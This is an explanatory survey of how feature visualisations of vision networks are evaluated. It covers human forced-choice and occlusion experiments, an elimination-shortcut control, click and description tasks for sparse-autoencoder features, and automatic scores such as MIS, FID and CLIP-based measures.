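Removing the cow from a visualisation shows whether the unit responds to cows, but not what a viewer would conclude from the picture. To find that out, researchers show people a visualisation and ask them to predict how the unit will respond to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used the standard test, a forced-choice task, to study the middle layers of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). The task works like prediction tests for saliency maps, except that participants predict the activation of one unit instead of the classifier's decision.

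### One trial, step by step

To prepare a trial, the researchers choose a channel, run 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and sort them by the channel's average activation. The trial then has five steps:

1. One side of the screen shows up to nine reference images that activate the channel strongly. Depending on the condition, these are optimised images or natural exemplars.
2. The other side shows the same number of reference images that produce the channel's lowest activations.
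3. Two new photographs, called query images, appear in the middle. One comes from near the top of the sorted list and the other from the bottom.
4. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
5. The screen shows the right answer.

Participants don't need to know about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told people without a technical background that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which new photograph would be another favourite. The channel's real activations determine the right answer, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures.

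### Why this is a partial joint test

The forced-choice task tests fidelity and intelligibility together, because participants score well only if the visualisation contains true information about the unit and they understand it. A low score doesn't show which of the two is missing, but how low it is gives a clue, since people who can't make sense of a picture have to guess and are right half the time, while people misled by it are right less often.

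Suppose that participants have learned the right thing in a share u of the trials, that the picture leads them to the wrong choice in a share m, and that they guess in the rest. Then

accuracy = u + 0.5·(1 − u − m)

Accuracy is 82 per cent both when u is 0.64 and m is 0 and when u is 0.74 and m is 0.10. Researchers therefore cannot use the average to tell confusing pictures from misleading ones, and would have to look for single units on which people score clearly below 50 per cent. That takes many responses per unit, because four right answers out of ten could easily be bad luck.

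A high score doesn't prove that viewers have identified what activates the unit. Viewers who mistake the grass unit of Geirhos and colleagues for a cow detector will still answer correctly if one query image shows a cow in a meadow and the other shows a kitchen. They will answer incorrectly only if the query images show cows and grass separately.

### Natural exemplars against optimised images

In the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested ten people familiar with neural networks on 45 channels of GoogLeNet. Participants were right 82±4 per cent of the time with images made with Olah and colleagues' method, and 92±2 per cent with natural exemplars (the margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with natural exemplars. Borowski and colleagues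 had included the exemplars only as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of whom had no relevant expertise, and used 80 channels. It varied the number and kind of reference images:

| Reference images on the screen | Natural exemplars | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73±4% | 64±5% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91±3% | 72±4% |

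Experts did no better than non-experts. Channels that researchers hand-picked because they looked easy to interpret were at most slightly easier than random ones, so published galleries may be more representative than critics feared.

One might object that natural exemplars have an unfair advantage when the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't tell us which kind of picture would help someone predict the response to an adversarial image, because no participant was asked to.

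The optimised images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the exemplars. Borowski and colleagues therefore also tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched the exemplars'. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. This is a problem for capping an activation score at the level of the strongest photographs, because such an image would get the maximum score although a viewer could probably learn little from it.

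### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters of optimised images can reasonably reply that natural exemplars may not show which of two features a unit responds to when the two usually appear together, as a dog's eyes and the rest of its face do. Optimisation should produce only what raises the activation. The ordinary task rarely tests this distinction, but *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that does.

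Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit, along with two copies of a new photograph. Each copy had a 90 × 90 pixel square covered with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The researchers had tried every position for the square, and they placed it where it left the activation highest in one copy and lowest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, which they could do reliably only if they knew which part of the photograph mattered.

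Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers also completed all of them:

| Reference images | Online participants | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67±4% | 69±5% |
| Natural exemplars | 67±3% | 73±3% |
| A mixture of both | 67±3% | 68±4% |
| Exemplars blurred everywhere except the most important patch | 66±3% | 70±4% |
| None | 60±3% | 62±3% |

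The optimised images had no advantage in the task that should have suited them best. All four kinds of picture raised people's accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points compared with seeing no pictures.

People could score 60 per cent without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well simple rules would do. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would score 63 per cent, and so would choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. A rule based on predicted human gaze would score 61 per cent, but one that favoured an uncovered centre would score only 49. Comparing people's scores with the 50 per cent expected by chance would therefore have exaggerated how much people learned from the visualisations.

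The questions were also hard. In some pairs, the two squares had fairly similar effects on the activation, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A fixed-size square may cover several features at once. The flat fill is less of a problem here than in deletion tests of saliency maps, because participants had to predict the activation of the altered photograph itself. But if a unit reacted to the edges of the square, even a perfect picture of its usual feature would not help.

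### Nine networks and harder questions

These two studies tested only GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the original task to nine networks, from GoogLeNet to the much larger ConvNeXt-B. They randomly chose 84 units from each network. For each network and type of reference image, 63 online participants completed 40 trials each, which gave 30 responses per unit. The full data set, including harder versions of the task, has more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

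With natural exemplars, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, and the networks differed little. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although GoogLeNet was the oldest and smallest. Optimised images helped less than exemplars for all seven networks tested with both. The researchers tested two vision transformers with exemplars only, because there was no generally accepted way to make optimised images for them.

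The researchers chose the settings for each unit so that its optimised images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Every optimised image would therefore have had a relative activation of at least 1. People still predicted the units' responses less well from these images than from photographs with lower activations, so a high activation score doesn't guarantee that people will learn from a picture how a unit responds to photographs.

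Optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from a standard one. This gives some experimental support to Gathers and colleagues, who had judged by eye that adversarial training made images more plausible. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained network.

The query images so far had come from the extremes of the activation range. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also took them from less extreme positions, such as the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, while keeping the reference images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply, even at the 99th percentile. They tried a harder version with optimised images on only one network, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The units people found easiest in the original task did not necessarily remain easy.

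This might be unfair to the participants if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and another at moderate ones. The researchers found that the distributions of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of strongly activating images. They concluded that the units' responses to the harder photographs were probably part of the same behaviour. But a smooth distribution can also contain several kinds of image, such as the tennis balls and tennis courts that activated the DINOv3 feature to different degrees. In either case, the results fit Geirhos and colleagues' argument that knowing a unit's maximum reveals little about how it responds to other images.

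When participants saw natural exemplars, their confident answers were right more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network. With optimised images, this was true of two networks at most, so participants had little idea when they had learned something from an image.

### A control with uninformative images

After the 2020 experiments, a few participants said they had sometimes worked by elimination. If one query photograph clearly matched the weakly activating images, they chose the other. Borowski and colleagues could not measure this shortcut with their no-reference condition, because that condition also removed the weakly activating images.

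In May 2026, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues published a control in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that measures how well people do when the strongly activating exemplars are uninformative. They repeated the 2023 task for two of the networks, but replaced those exemplars with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what the unit responds to. The weakly activating images stayed the same. In one example these images show corn, so a participant can rule out a query photograph of corn without any idea of what activates the unit.

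If the task measured only understanding of the strongly activating images, accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6 per cent for the transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, interval 51.3 to 55.9). The shortcut therefore helped more with ResNet-50 than with ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
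| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from the published scores, which reverses the order of the two networks. The reversal depends on the use of subtraction. Suppose that participants understand the unit in a share k of the trials and fall back on the shortcut in the rest, where their accuracy is the baseline b. Then accuracy = k + (1 − k)·b, which gives

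k = (accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

This is the last row of the table, where the networks are almost level and ResNet-50 is marginally ahead. The control is good evidence that the two networks cannot be ranked by raw accuracy, but the evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret is much weaker.

Whether elimination is a flaw is also debatable. The weakly activating images are part of the explanation, and someone who learns from them that a unit doesn't respond to corn has learned something true. Elimination becomes a problem when researchers want to know whether people understood what the unit *does* respond to, which is what a feature visualisation is usually meant to show.

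A comparison of visualisation methods needs a control for each method, but Colin and colleagues ran theirs only with natural exemplars. Weakly activating photographs may be easier to match with a query photograph than weakly activating optimised images are. If so, the elimination shortcut would help more in the natural condition. It can't explain the whole advantage of exemplars, though, because in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, exemplars were still 9 points ahead when participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

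### Two tasks without a wrong alternative

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no second photograph to rule out. In one, participants click where they think a feature appears in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in words. The features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of each model's image encoder.

Before either task, participants studied an image optimised with MACO, nine natural exemplars, and a heat map for each exemplar marking where the feature responds. Because every participant saw all three together, the study compares models rather than visualisation methods. Its results can't show whether the optimised image helped, made no difference or distracted people from the exemplars. To test this, researchers would have to give different groups different parts of the explanation, as the earlier studies did.

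Colin and colleagues also designed the sampling for comparing models. They chose one random photograph for each of 559 broad classes and picked the three features that contributed most to each model's prediction for it, leaving out features that were active on more than 10 per cent of image patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model, which covered between 545 and 1,305 different features because some came up repeatedly. Using the same photographs for every model makes it more likely that the features have similar roles across models.

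Most features received only one or a few clicks. In a pilot study with 80 neurons, Colin and colleagues had found that a model's average score was more stable when they tested more neurons than when they collected more answers about each one. Part of that result was inevitable, because a sample of 60 neurons out of 80 will closely resemble the full set. Testing more neurons is still sound advice for scoring a whole model, but judging whether a particular visualisation works requires many responses to it, like the 30 per unit in the 2023 study.

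### Scoring a click

The researchers compute a heat map of the feature for the new photograph and read its value where the participant clicked. They calculate p, the share of the heat map's pixels with values no higher than that value. A click at the 90th percentile has p = 0.9.

Percentiles alone are hard to compare because some features respond in one small spot and others across most of the image. Colin and colleagues therefore also find p_μ, the percentile of the map's mean value, and give a click at that level a score of 0.5:

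- If p is below p_μ, the score is 0.5 − 0.5·(p_μ − p)/p_μ.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.5 + 0.5·(p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ).

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2/0.3 = 0.83, and a click at the 35th scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.25. The lowest point of the map scores close to 0 and the highest scores 1.

A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its expected score is 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ. This equals 0.5 only when the mean lies at the 50th percentile, although Colin and colleagues call the score chance-anchored. Random clicks would average 0.40 in the example above, and 0.30 for a more concentrated feature with its mean at the 90th percentile.

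Someone who has learned nothing from the visualisations will probably click on the main object rather than at random. Colin and colleagues chose features for their contribution to the classification of a photograph, and such features are likely to lie on objects. A person with no understanding might therefore score well above 0.5, just as always pointing at the centre can do well in the pointing game. The researchers report no control with uninformative images for their click task, so they cannot rule out the problem they found in the forced-choice task, where the baseline differed between models.

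### A saliency method as the answer key

In the click task, the right answer comes from the saliency method RISE instead of the unit's real activations. If a RISE map is wrong, a participant who understands the feature perfectly may lose points. Participants also study RISE maps before they click, so if RISE consistently exaggerated the outlines of objects, for example, they could learn this bias and gain points from it.

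To check how much depends on RISE, Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with HSIC, another method that works by altering the image. The two methods mostly agreed on where a feature was strongest. The median scores still changed:

| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 0.860 | 0.738 |
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 0.803 | 0.692 |
| CLIP | 0.797 | 0.722 |
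| DINOv3 | 0.796 | 0.724 |
| SigLIP | 0.714 | 0.578 |
| DINOv2 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

Colin and colleagues say that the models stay in broadly the same order, and the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.71. With only six models, that correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). ViT-B remains first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 0.064 to 0.014, and ViT-S falls from second to fourth. Agreement between RISE and HSIC is also limited evidence of fidelity, because altering an image could bias both methods in the same way.

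A useful extra check would be to score the clicks against the feature's activation at each image patch, which the sparse autoencoder provides directly. These activations would also be an imperfect answer key, because by the last layer of a transformer, the activation at one patch can depend on information from elsewhere in the image.

### Scoring a description

In the second task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For this task, Colin and colleagues chose about 300 features per model to cover the full range of click scores. They calculated two results from the descriptions.

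The first measure is how well a person's description fits the exemplars. The researchers cut a small patch from each of the nine exemplars, around the point where RISE locates the feature. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to turn the patches and the description into lists of numbers, and then calculate the average similarity between the description and the patches. Descriptions paired with patches from a different feature score 0.19 on average, while those paired with patches from the right feature score between 0.13 and 0.35. Colin and colleagues call this score plausibility, but it measures whether people's words match the exemplars, not whether the explanation matches their expectations.

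The second result is agreement, the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. This is close to a direct measure of intelligibility, since it tests whether people form a shared idea of what they see, but it doesn't test whether that idea is right. If nine exemplars show cows on grass, everyone may write "cow", and agreement will be high even if the unit responds only to the grass. The fit with the exemplars may also be high, unless the patches exclude the cow. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching text with images cannot directly establish whether a description captures the feature.

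Participants' confidence helps to interpret low scores. If people are unsure and disagree, the explanation is probably ambiguous. If they are confident but their descriptions fit the exemplars badly, the explanation has probably misled them. Average accuracy in a forced-choice task does not distinguish these cases.

### Results for six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the six models were supervised, meaning that researchers had trained them on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which learn from much larger collections and serve many purposes. The table gives the median click, fit and agreement scores, with the click scores from RISE shown as percentages:

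| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Fit of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, did better than all of them on clicks, fit and agreement. The differences in fit are small, but ViT-B kept its lead when the researchers replaced CLIP with six other scoring models. The order among the foundation models was less stable. With BLIP as the scoring model, CLIP's own features dropped from first to third of the four.

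The paper's title refers to its finding that a model's ability does not predict how interpretable it is. None of the correlations between interpretability and performance on three visual tasks was statistically significant. But with only six models, a correlation had to be about 0.8 or stronger to reach significance, and some came close. Better segmentation (dividing an image into its objects) was correlated with descriptions that fit less well (−0.77, p = 0.07). All the correlations with classification and segmentation were negative, so the data don't rule out a trade-off between ability and interpretability.

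The scores did correlate with how concentrated a model's features were in the image, at 0.91 for click scores, 0.99 for fit and 0.82 for agreement. The researchers measured concentration on RISE maps, which also provided the answers for the clicks and the patches for the fit, so the correlation with agreement is the most independent of the three. The link with concentration may hold only for averages over models. In the 2023 forced-choice study, Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within each network and found no reliable relationship between accuracy and how localised a unit's activation was.

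Confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions (0.34 for fit and 0.30 for agreement). People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but the model came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on fit. It would have ranked first in a survey that asked participants how well they understood the features.

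## Replacing human judges with automatic scores

The 2023 forced-choice study covered 767 units in nine networks and cost about 12,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that running the same task on every unit of 835 networks, more than 70 million units, would cost over a billion dollars. They wrote a program that does the task in place of human judges and takes less than an hour per network on one graphics processor.

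Researchers who design visualisation methods have a similar problem, because every new version of a method would need new participants. They mostly rely on automatic scores for how realistic or recognisable the images are. These scores are useful only if they match human judgements on the question the researcher wants to answer.

### The forced-choice task without people

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) uses the same trial that people see. Each trial has nine images that activate the unit strongly (E⁺), nine that activate it weakly (E⁻), and two query photographs, one strongly activating (q⁺) and one weakly activating (q⁻). DreamSim, a model that measures how similar two images are, takes the participant's place. Its developers tuned it to match human judgements.

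Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query photograph and the nine images in a set. The program calculates

d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/α))

The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit. Zimmermann and colleagues set α to 0.16 by matching the human results for 5 per cent of the 767 units. It is the only number they fitted, so they had little opportunity to tailor the score to the data. (α must divide d here. Similarities cannot exceed 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never produce the scores of 0.99 that they report.)

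Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has averages of 0.35 and 0.45. Then d = 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30, and p = 0.87.

The program can also work by elimination, as some human participants did. If the strongly activating images were uninformative, both query photographs might have a similarity of 0.35 to them. With the other values unchanged, d would be 0.15 and p would be 0.72, even though the comparison gives no information about what activates the unit. The MIS therefore has the same weakness that the 2026 control showed in the human task.

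### Agreement with people

A network's average MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average accuracy in the 2023 study. For single units the correlation was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues put the highest achievable correlation for single units at about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give only a rough estimate of how well people understand the unit.

A high correlation is harder to achieve for single units than for network averages. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, the correlations for network averages remained strong, but those for single units fell to 0.50 and 0.70. Averaging over dozens of units cancels many errors, so an automatic score can rank networks well and still be unreliable for any one unit.

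The team then tested the MIS on units that people had not yet been tested on. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and 236 people did the task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with the random units from the earlier study in between. The correlation between MIS and human performance on single units was 0.85. This is strong evidence because the predictions came before the human data, although choosing units from both extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

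These tests used natural exemplars. For optimised images, the paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between network averages and gives no figure for single units. These results don't show whether the MIS can identify which of two visualisations of the *same* unit will help people more, which someone comparing visualisation methods needs to know.

### What the score found in 835 networks

The average MIS ranged from 0.80 to 0.91 across networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, which fits the 2023 finding that no other network was easier for people to interpret. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored only slightly above chance.

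Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked the MIS of a ResNet-50 during training. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to recognise.

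A smaller experiment compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the original units. The SAEs offered no clear benefit for a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.91, but they raised the average for a ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

Elimination could affect the ranking of networks. In the 2026 control, people's accuracy with uninformative images differed by 6.4 percentage points between two networks, and the whole range across the 835 networks is only 11 points. Elimination could also affect the link with classification accuracy, because it may work less well in more accurate networks.

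### Scores for realism and recognisability

Papers that propose a visualisation method often compare it with others by three kinds of score:

| Score | What it calculates | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet inception distance (FID) | How far a set of visualisations is from a set of photographs, in the features of a network | Realism |
| Transfer score | The share of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class | Recognisability to similar networks |
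| CLIP zero-shot score | The share of visualisations for which the intended class name is CLIP's closest match | Recognisability to a model trained on images and text |

FID compares the mean and spread of features in two sets of images. For a single feature, it is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s the standard deviation in each set. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in photographs, and 8 and 1 in visualisations, FID is 9 + 1 = 10. The full formula compares all features together and accounts for the correlations between them. A lower FID is better. Because FID describes a whole set of images, it cannot be used to identify individual bad ones.

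For the CLIP score, Görgün and colleagues inserted each ImageNet class name into 80 phrases such as "a photo of a {label}". They averaged CLIP's representations of the phrases for each class and checked which of the 1,000 classes was closest to the visualisation.

No score in the table measures understanding, because none involves predicting how a unit will respond to a new image. The scores can also penalise a faithful picture. For the classifier that recognises huskies by snow, an accurate visualisation of the "husky" unit would show snow. CLIP would probably match it with a ski slope, so it would be scored as a failure. A portrait of a husky would be scored as a success, even though it hides the classifier's reliance on snow. The two recognition scores also need a class name, so they cannot be used for hidden units that have none.

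### The evaluation of MACO

MACO fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in natural images. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues compared it with the method of Olah and colleagues and an older one that optimises pixels directly. They made 500 visualisations of ImageNet classes for each of three networks. The distance in the table is their "plausibility" score, which measures how far an image is, in the network's intermediate layers, from photographs of its class. The transfer figures are averages over six other classifiers.

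| | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FID (lower is better)** | | | |
| MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Pixel optimisation | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| **Distance from class photographs (lower is better)** | | | |
| MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| Pixel optimisation | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
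| **Average transfer score (higher is better)** | | | |
| MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO came first on every score, but the size of its lead varied widely from score to score. On ResNetV2, its FID was less than 2 per cent better than that of Olah and colleagues' method, while its transfer score was more than twice as high. Among MACO's images, those for ResNetV2 had the worst FID but were the easiest for other classifiers to recognise.

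Fel and colleagues left out methods with learned priors, which have a built-in advantage on realism, but MACO has a milder form of the same advantage because it takes its frequencies from natural images. They also found that removing MACO's random cropping and noise raised the activation of the class unit from 5.05 to 11.7 but worsened FID from 208 to 325.

They then tested 174 people on the task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. People who had seen MACO images did significantly better than those who had seen images made with Olah and colleagues' method. The latter group did not differ significantly from people who had seen no visualisations. The automatic and human rankings of the two methods therefore agree. However, the units were all in the output layer, where participants mostly need to recognise the class. The study also had no group that saw natural exemplars,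 which had helped participants more than optimised images in earlier experiments with hidden units.

In interpreting their scores, Fel and colleagues caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue that the network has learned.

### The evaluation of VITAL

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches an image's activations to those of reference photographs. DeepInversion is an older method that also uses feature statistics. The table gives the CLIP score in per cent, then the FID computed on ResNet50 features.

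| Network | Photographs (CLIP only) | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Olah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1 | 66.6 / 59 | 29.9 / 36 | 12.9 / 361 | 6.7 / 422 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 / 89 | – | 7.2 / 370 | 2.8 / 454 |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6 | 58.7 / 79 | 10.0 / 93 | 9.3 / 419 | 4.9 / 410 |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8 | 68.2 / 128 | – | 3.9 / 372 | 1.7 / 448 |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8 | 56.0 / 174 | – | 17.5 / 281 | 10.3 / 332 |

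VITAL's good FID score is weak evidence of quality, because FID measures much the same similarity that VITAL optimises. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. The CLIP score is a fairer test, because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the images.

Using fewer reference photographs can improve FID while making the images less recognisable. With five photographs per class instead of 50, VITAL's FID for ResNet50 improved from 59 to 40, but its CLIP score fell from 66.6 to 57.6 per cent. When the researchers added 20 photographs from other classes to the references, the CLIP score fell to 47.3 per cent. ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of the images to the intended class, so its classifications did not show that the references were contaminated.

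FID also depends on the network that supplies the features. For DenseNet121, VITAL scored better than DeepInversion with features from ResNet50 (79 against 93) but worse with features from DenseNet121 itself (0.27 against 0.20). The same switch in features also reversed the ranking of MACO and Olah and colleagues' method on ConvNeXt and ViT-L-32. The main paper states that all its FID scores use ResNet50's features, but its table contains the scores that the supplement lists under each network's own features.

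Settings can matter as much as the method. In the MACO paper, other classifiers recognised 91 per cent of the MACO images for ResNetV2. In the VITAL paper, ResNet50 recognised only 29 per cent of the MACO images made for it. The two studies used different networks, but they also used different image sizes, 512 pixels in the first and 224 in the second. Görgün and colleagues also tried MACO at 1,024 pixels and thought the larger images were easier for people to read, but every automatic score got worse, and the CLIP score fell from 12.9 to 1.6 per cent.

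### Three tasks for 58 people

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to do three tasks:

1. Given a class name, rate from 1 to 5 how well a visualisation reflects it.
2. Given image patches that strongly activate a hidden unit, rate from 1 to 5 how well a visualisation matches them.
3. Given only a visualisation of a class, describe it in a word or short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the hidden class name.

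VITAL came first in all three tasks. In the first two, it received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as its competitors. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs.

The first task measures plausibility, because the name tells people what to expect. The second favours VITAL, because for hidden units the method uses strongly activating patches as its references, and people judged how well the result resembled such patches. The third is the most informative, because people had to form their own idea of the picture, but it measures whether they could name the class rather than whether they could predict the network's responses.

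A second study, with 42 people, used a forced-choice task based on the protocol that Fel and colleagues had followed. It makes a direct comparison with the automatic scores for ResNet50 possible:

| Method | FID | CLIP score | People correct, class units | People correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 59 | 66.6% | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 36 | 29.9% | 100% | – |
| MACO | 361 | 12.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
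| Olah and colleagues' method | 422 | 6.7% | 90.5% | 87.3% |

People's accuracy is consistent with the CLIP ranking, although VITAL and DeepInversion tied. FID put DeepInversion ahead of VITAL, whereas participants were slightly more confident with VITAL (2.81 against 2.62 out of 3). But the CLIP score greatly exaggerates the differences in people's accuracy. VITAL's score was ten times that of Olah and colleagues' method, but people's accuracy on class units was less than ten percentage points higher. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method. If that is the number, the gap is only four answers and could be due to chance. For hidden units, VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers out of 126. The study used only four class units and nine hidden ones, so it can support only a broad ordering of the methods.

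### A language model as explainer and participant

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated a different test for features of sparse autoencoders. A language model has to describe a feature in words and then predict its activations from that description. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe every patch.
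2. Take five images that strongly activate the feature. Give a language model the captions and the activation of each patch on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the patches with high activations have in common.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions of ten new images, five strongly activating and five random. Ask it to predict the activation of each patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

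In one example, the model concluded that a feature responded to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. It often predicted 8 or 9 where the true value was 5, but such differences in scale don't affect correlation.

Chiaburu and colleagues scored three types of SAE on three vision models and three datasets, and the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. As a control, they shuffled the captions in one of these set-ups, and the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depended on what the captions described. The score in the same set-up also depended on the language model, ranging from 0.20 with the smallest model to 0.35 with a larger one.

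A low score may therefore arise because the feature is hard to understand, the caption leaves out the texture that matters, or the language model reasons badly. The researchers acknowledge this and note that most of the explanations used rather general terms.

In their small check with people, sixteen participants gave usable answers about two features, one for branches and one for water. They saw the images instead of captions, wrote an explanation and predicted activations on a scale from 0 to 2. The language model scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

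That correlation shows that the language model and people tended to find the same images easy. A score for SAEs has to identify which features people understand, and two features, both with an obvious subject, are too few to show that the language model can do this. The language model also scored higher than people did, which raises the concern that it may be able to use an explanation that people cannot.

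The study's other main finding is that common measures of SAE quality mostly did not correlate with this score or with each other. One of them, the Monosemanticity Score, measures how alike the images that activate a feature are, and its developers had also checked it against human judgments. The formula may explain part of the disagreement. It multiplies the similarity of two images by the feature's activation in each, then averages over all pairs of images in the dataset. If a feature is fully active in 10 identical images out of 1,000 and inactive in the rest, its score is 90/999,000, or about 0.0001. Rare features therefore get low scores however alike the images that activate them are, and the three types of SAE differed greatly in how often their features were active.

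### Validating a stand-in

The human data used to validate a score have to match the decision that the score will inform. To choose between visualisation methods, researchers need people's results for several methods on the same units, including units and methods that were not used to tune the score. Zimmermann and colleagues' test on new units is the best example to follow, but it used the same type of explanation throughout.

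An automatic score should also respond to uninformative explanations as people do. Repeating the 2026 control with DreamSim in place of the participants would be an easy way to test this for the MIS. If the MIS stayed well above people's accuracy in that control, DreamSim would be relying on elimination more than people do.

The photographs in the VITAL table can serve as a similar control for the CLIP score. They were ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and nobody chose them to explain a unit, yet they scored between 65 and 71 per cent. VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 scored higher than the photographs. Pictures that reveal almost nothing about the network can therefore get a high CLIP score.

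Finally, researchers should repeat the scoring with several encoders, the models that turn images into features. The changes in FID rankings, and the fall from 0.80 to 0.50 when LPIPS replaced DreamSim, show how much the results can depend on the encoder. Encoders trained on the same photographs may share errors, so at least one should be trained on different data from the network under study. If two encoders rank the methods differently, only a test with people can show which ranking to trust.

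## Whether fidelity and plausibility pull against each other

Researchers disagree about whether making a picture more faithful makes it less plausible. If it always did, they would have to decide how much of one property to give up for the other. Zhou and colleagues think the two goals often conflict, but *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) concludes from experiments on text that a method can achieve both.

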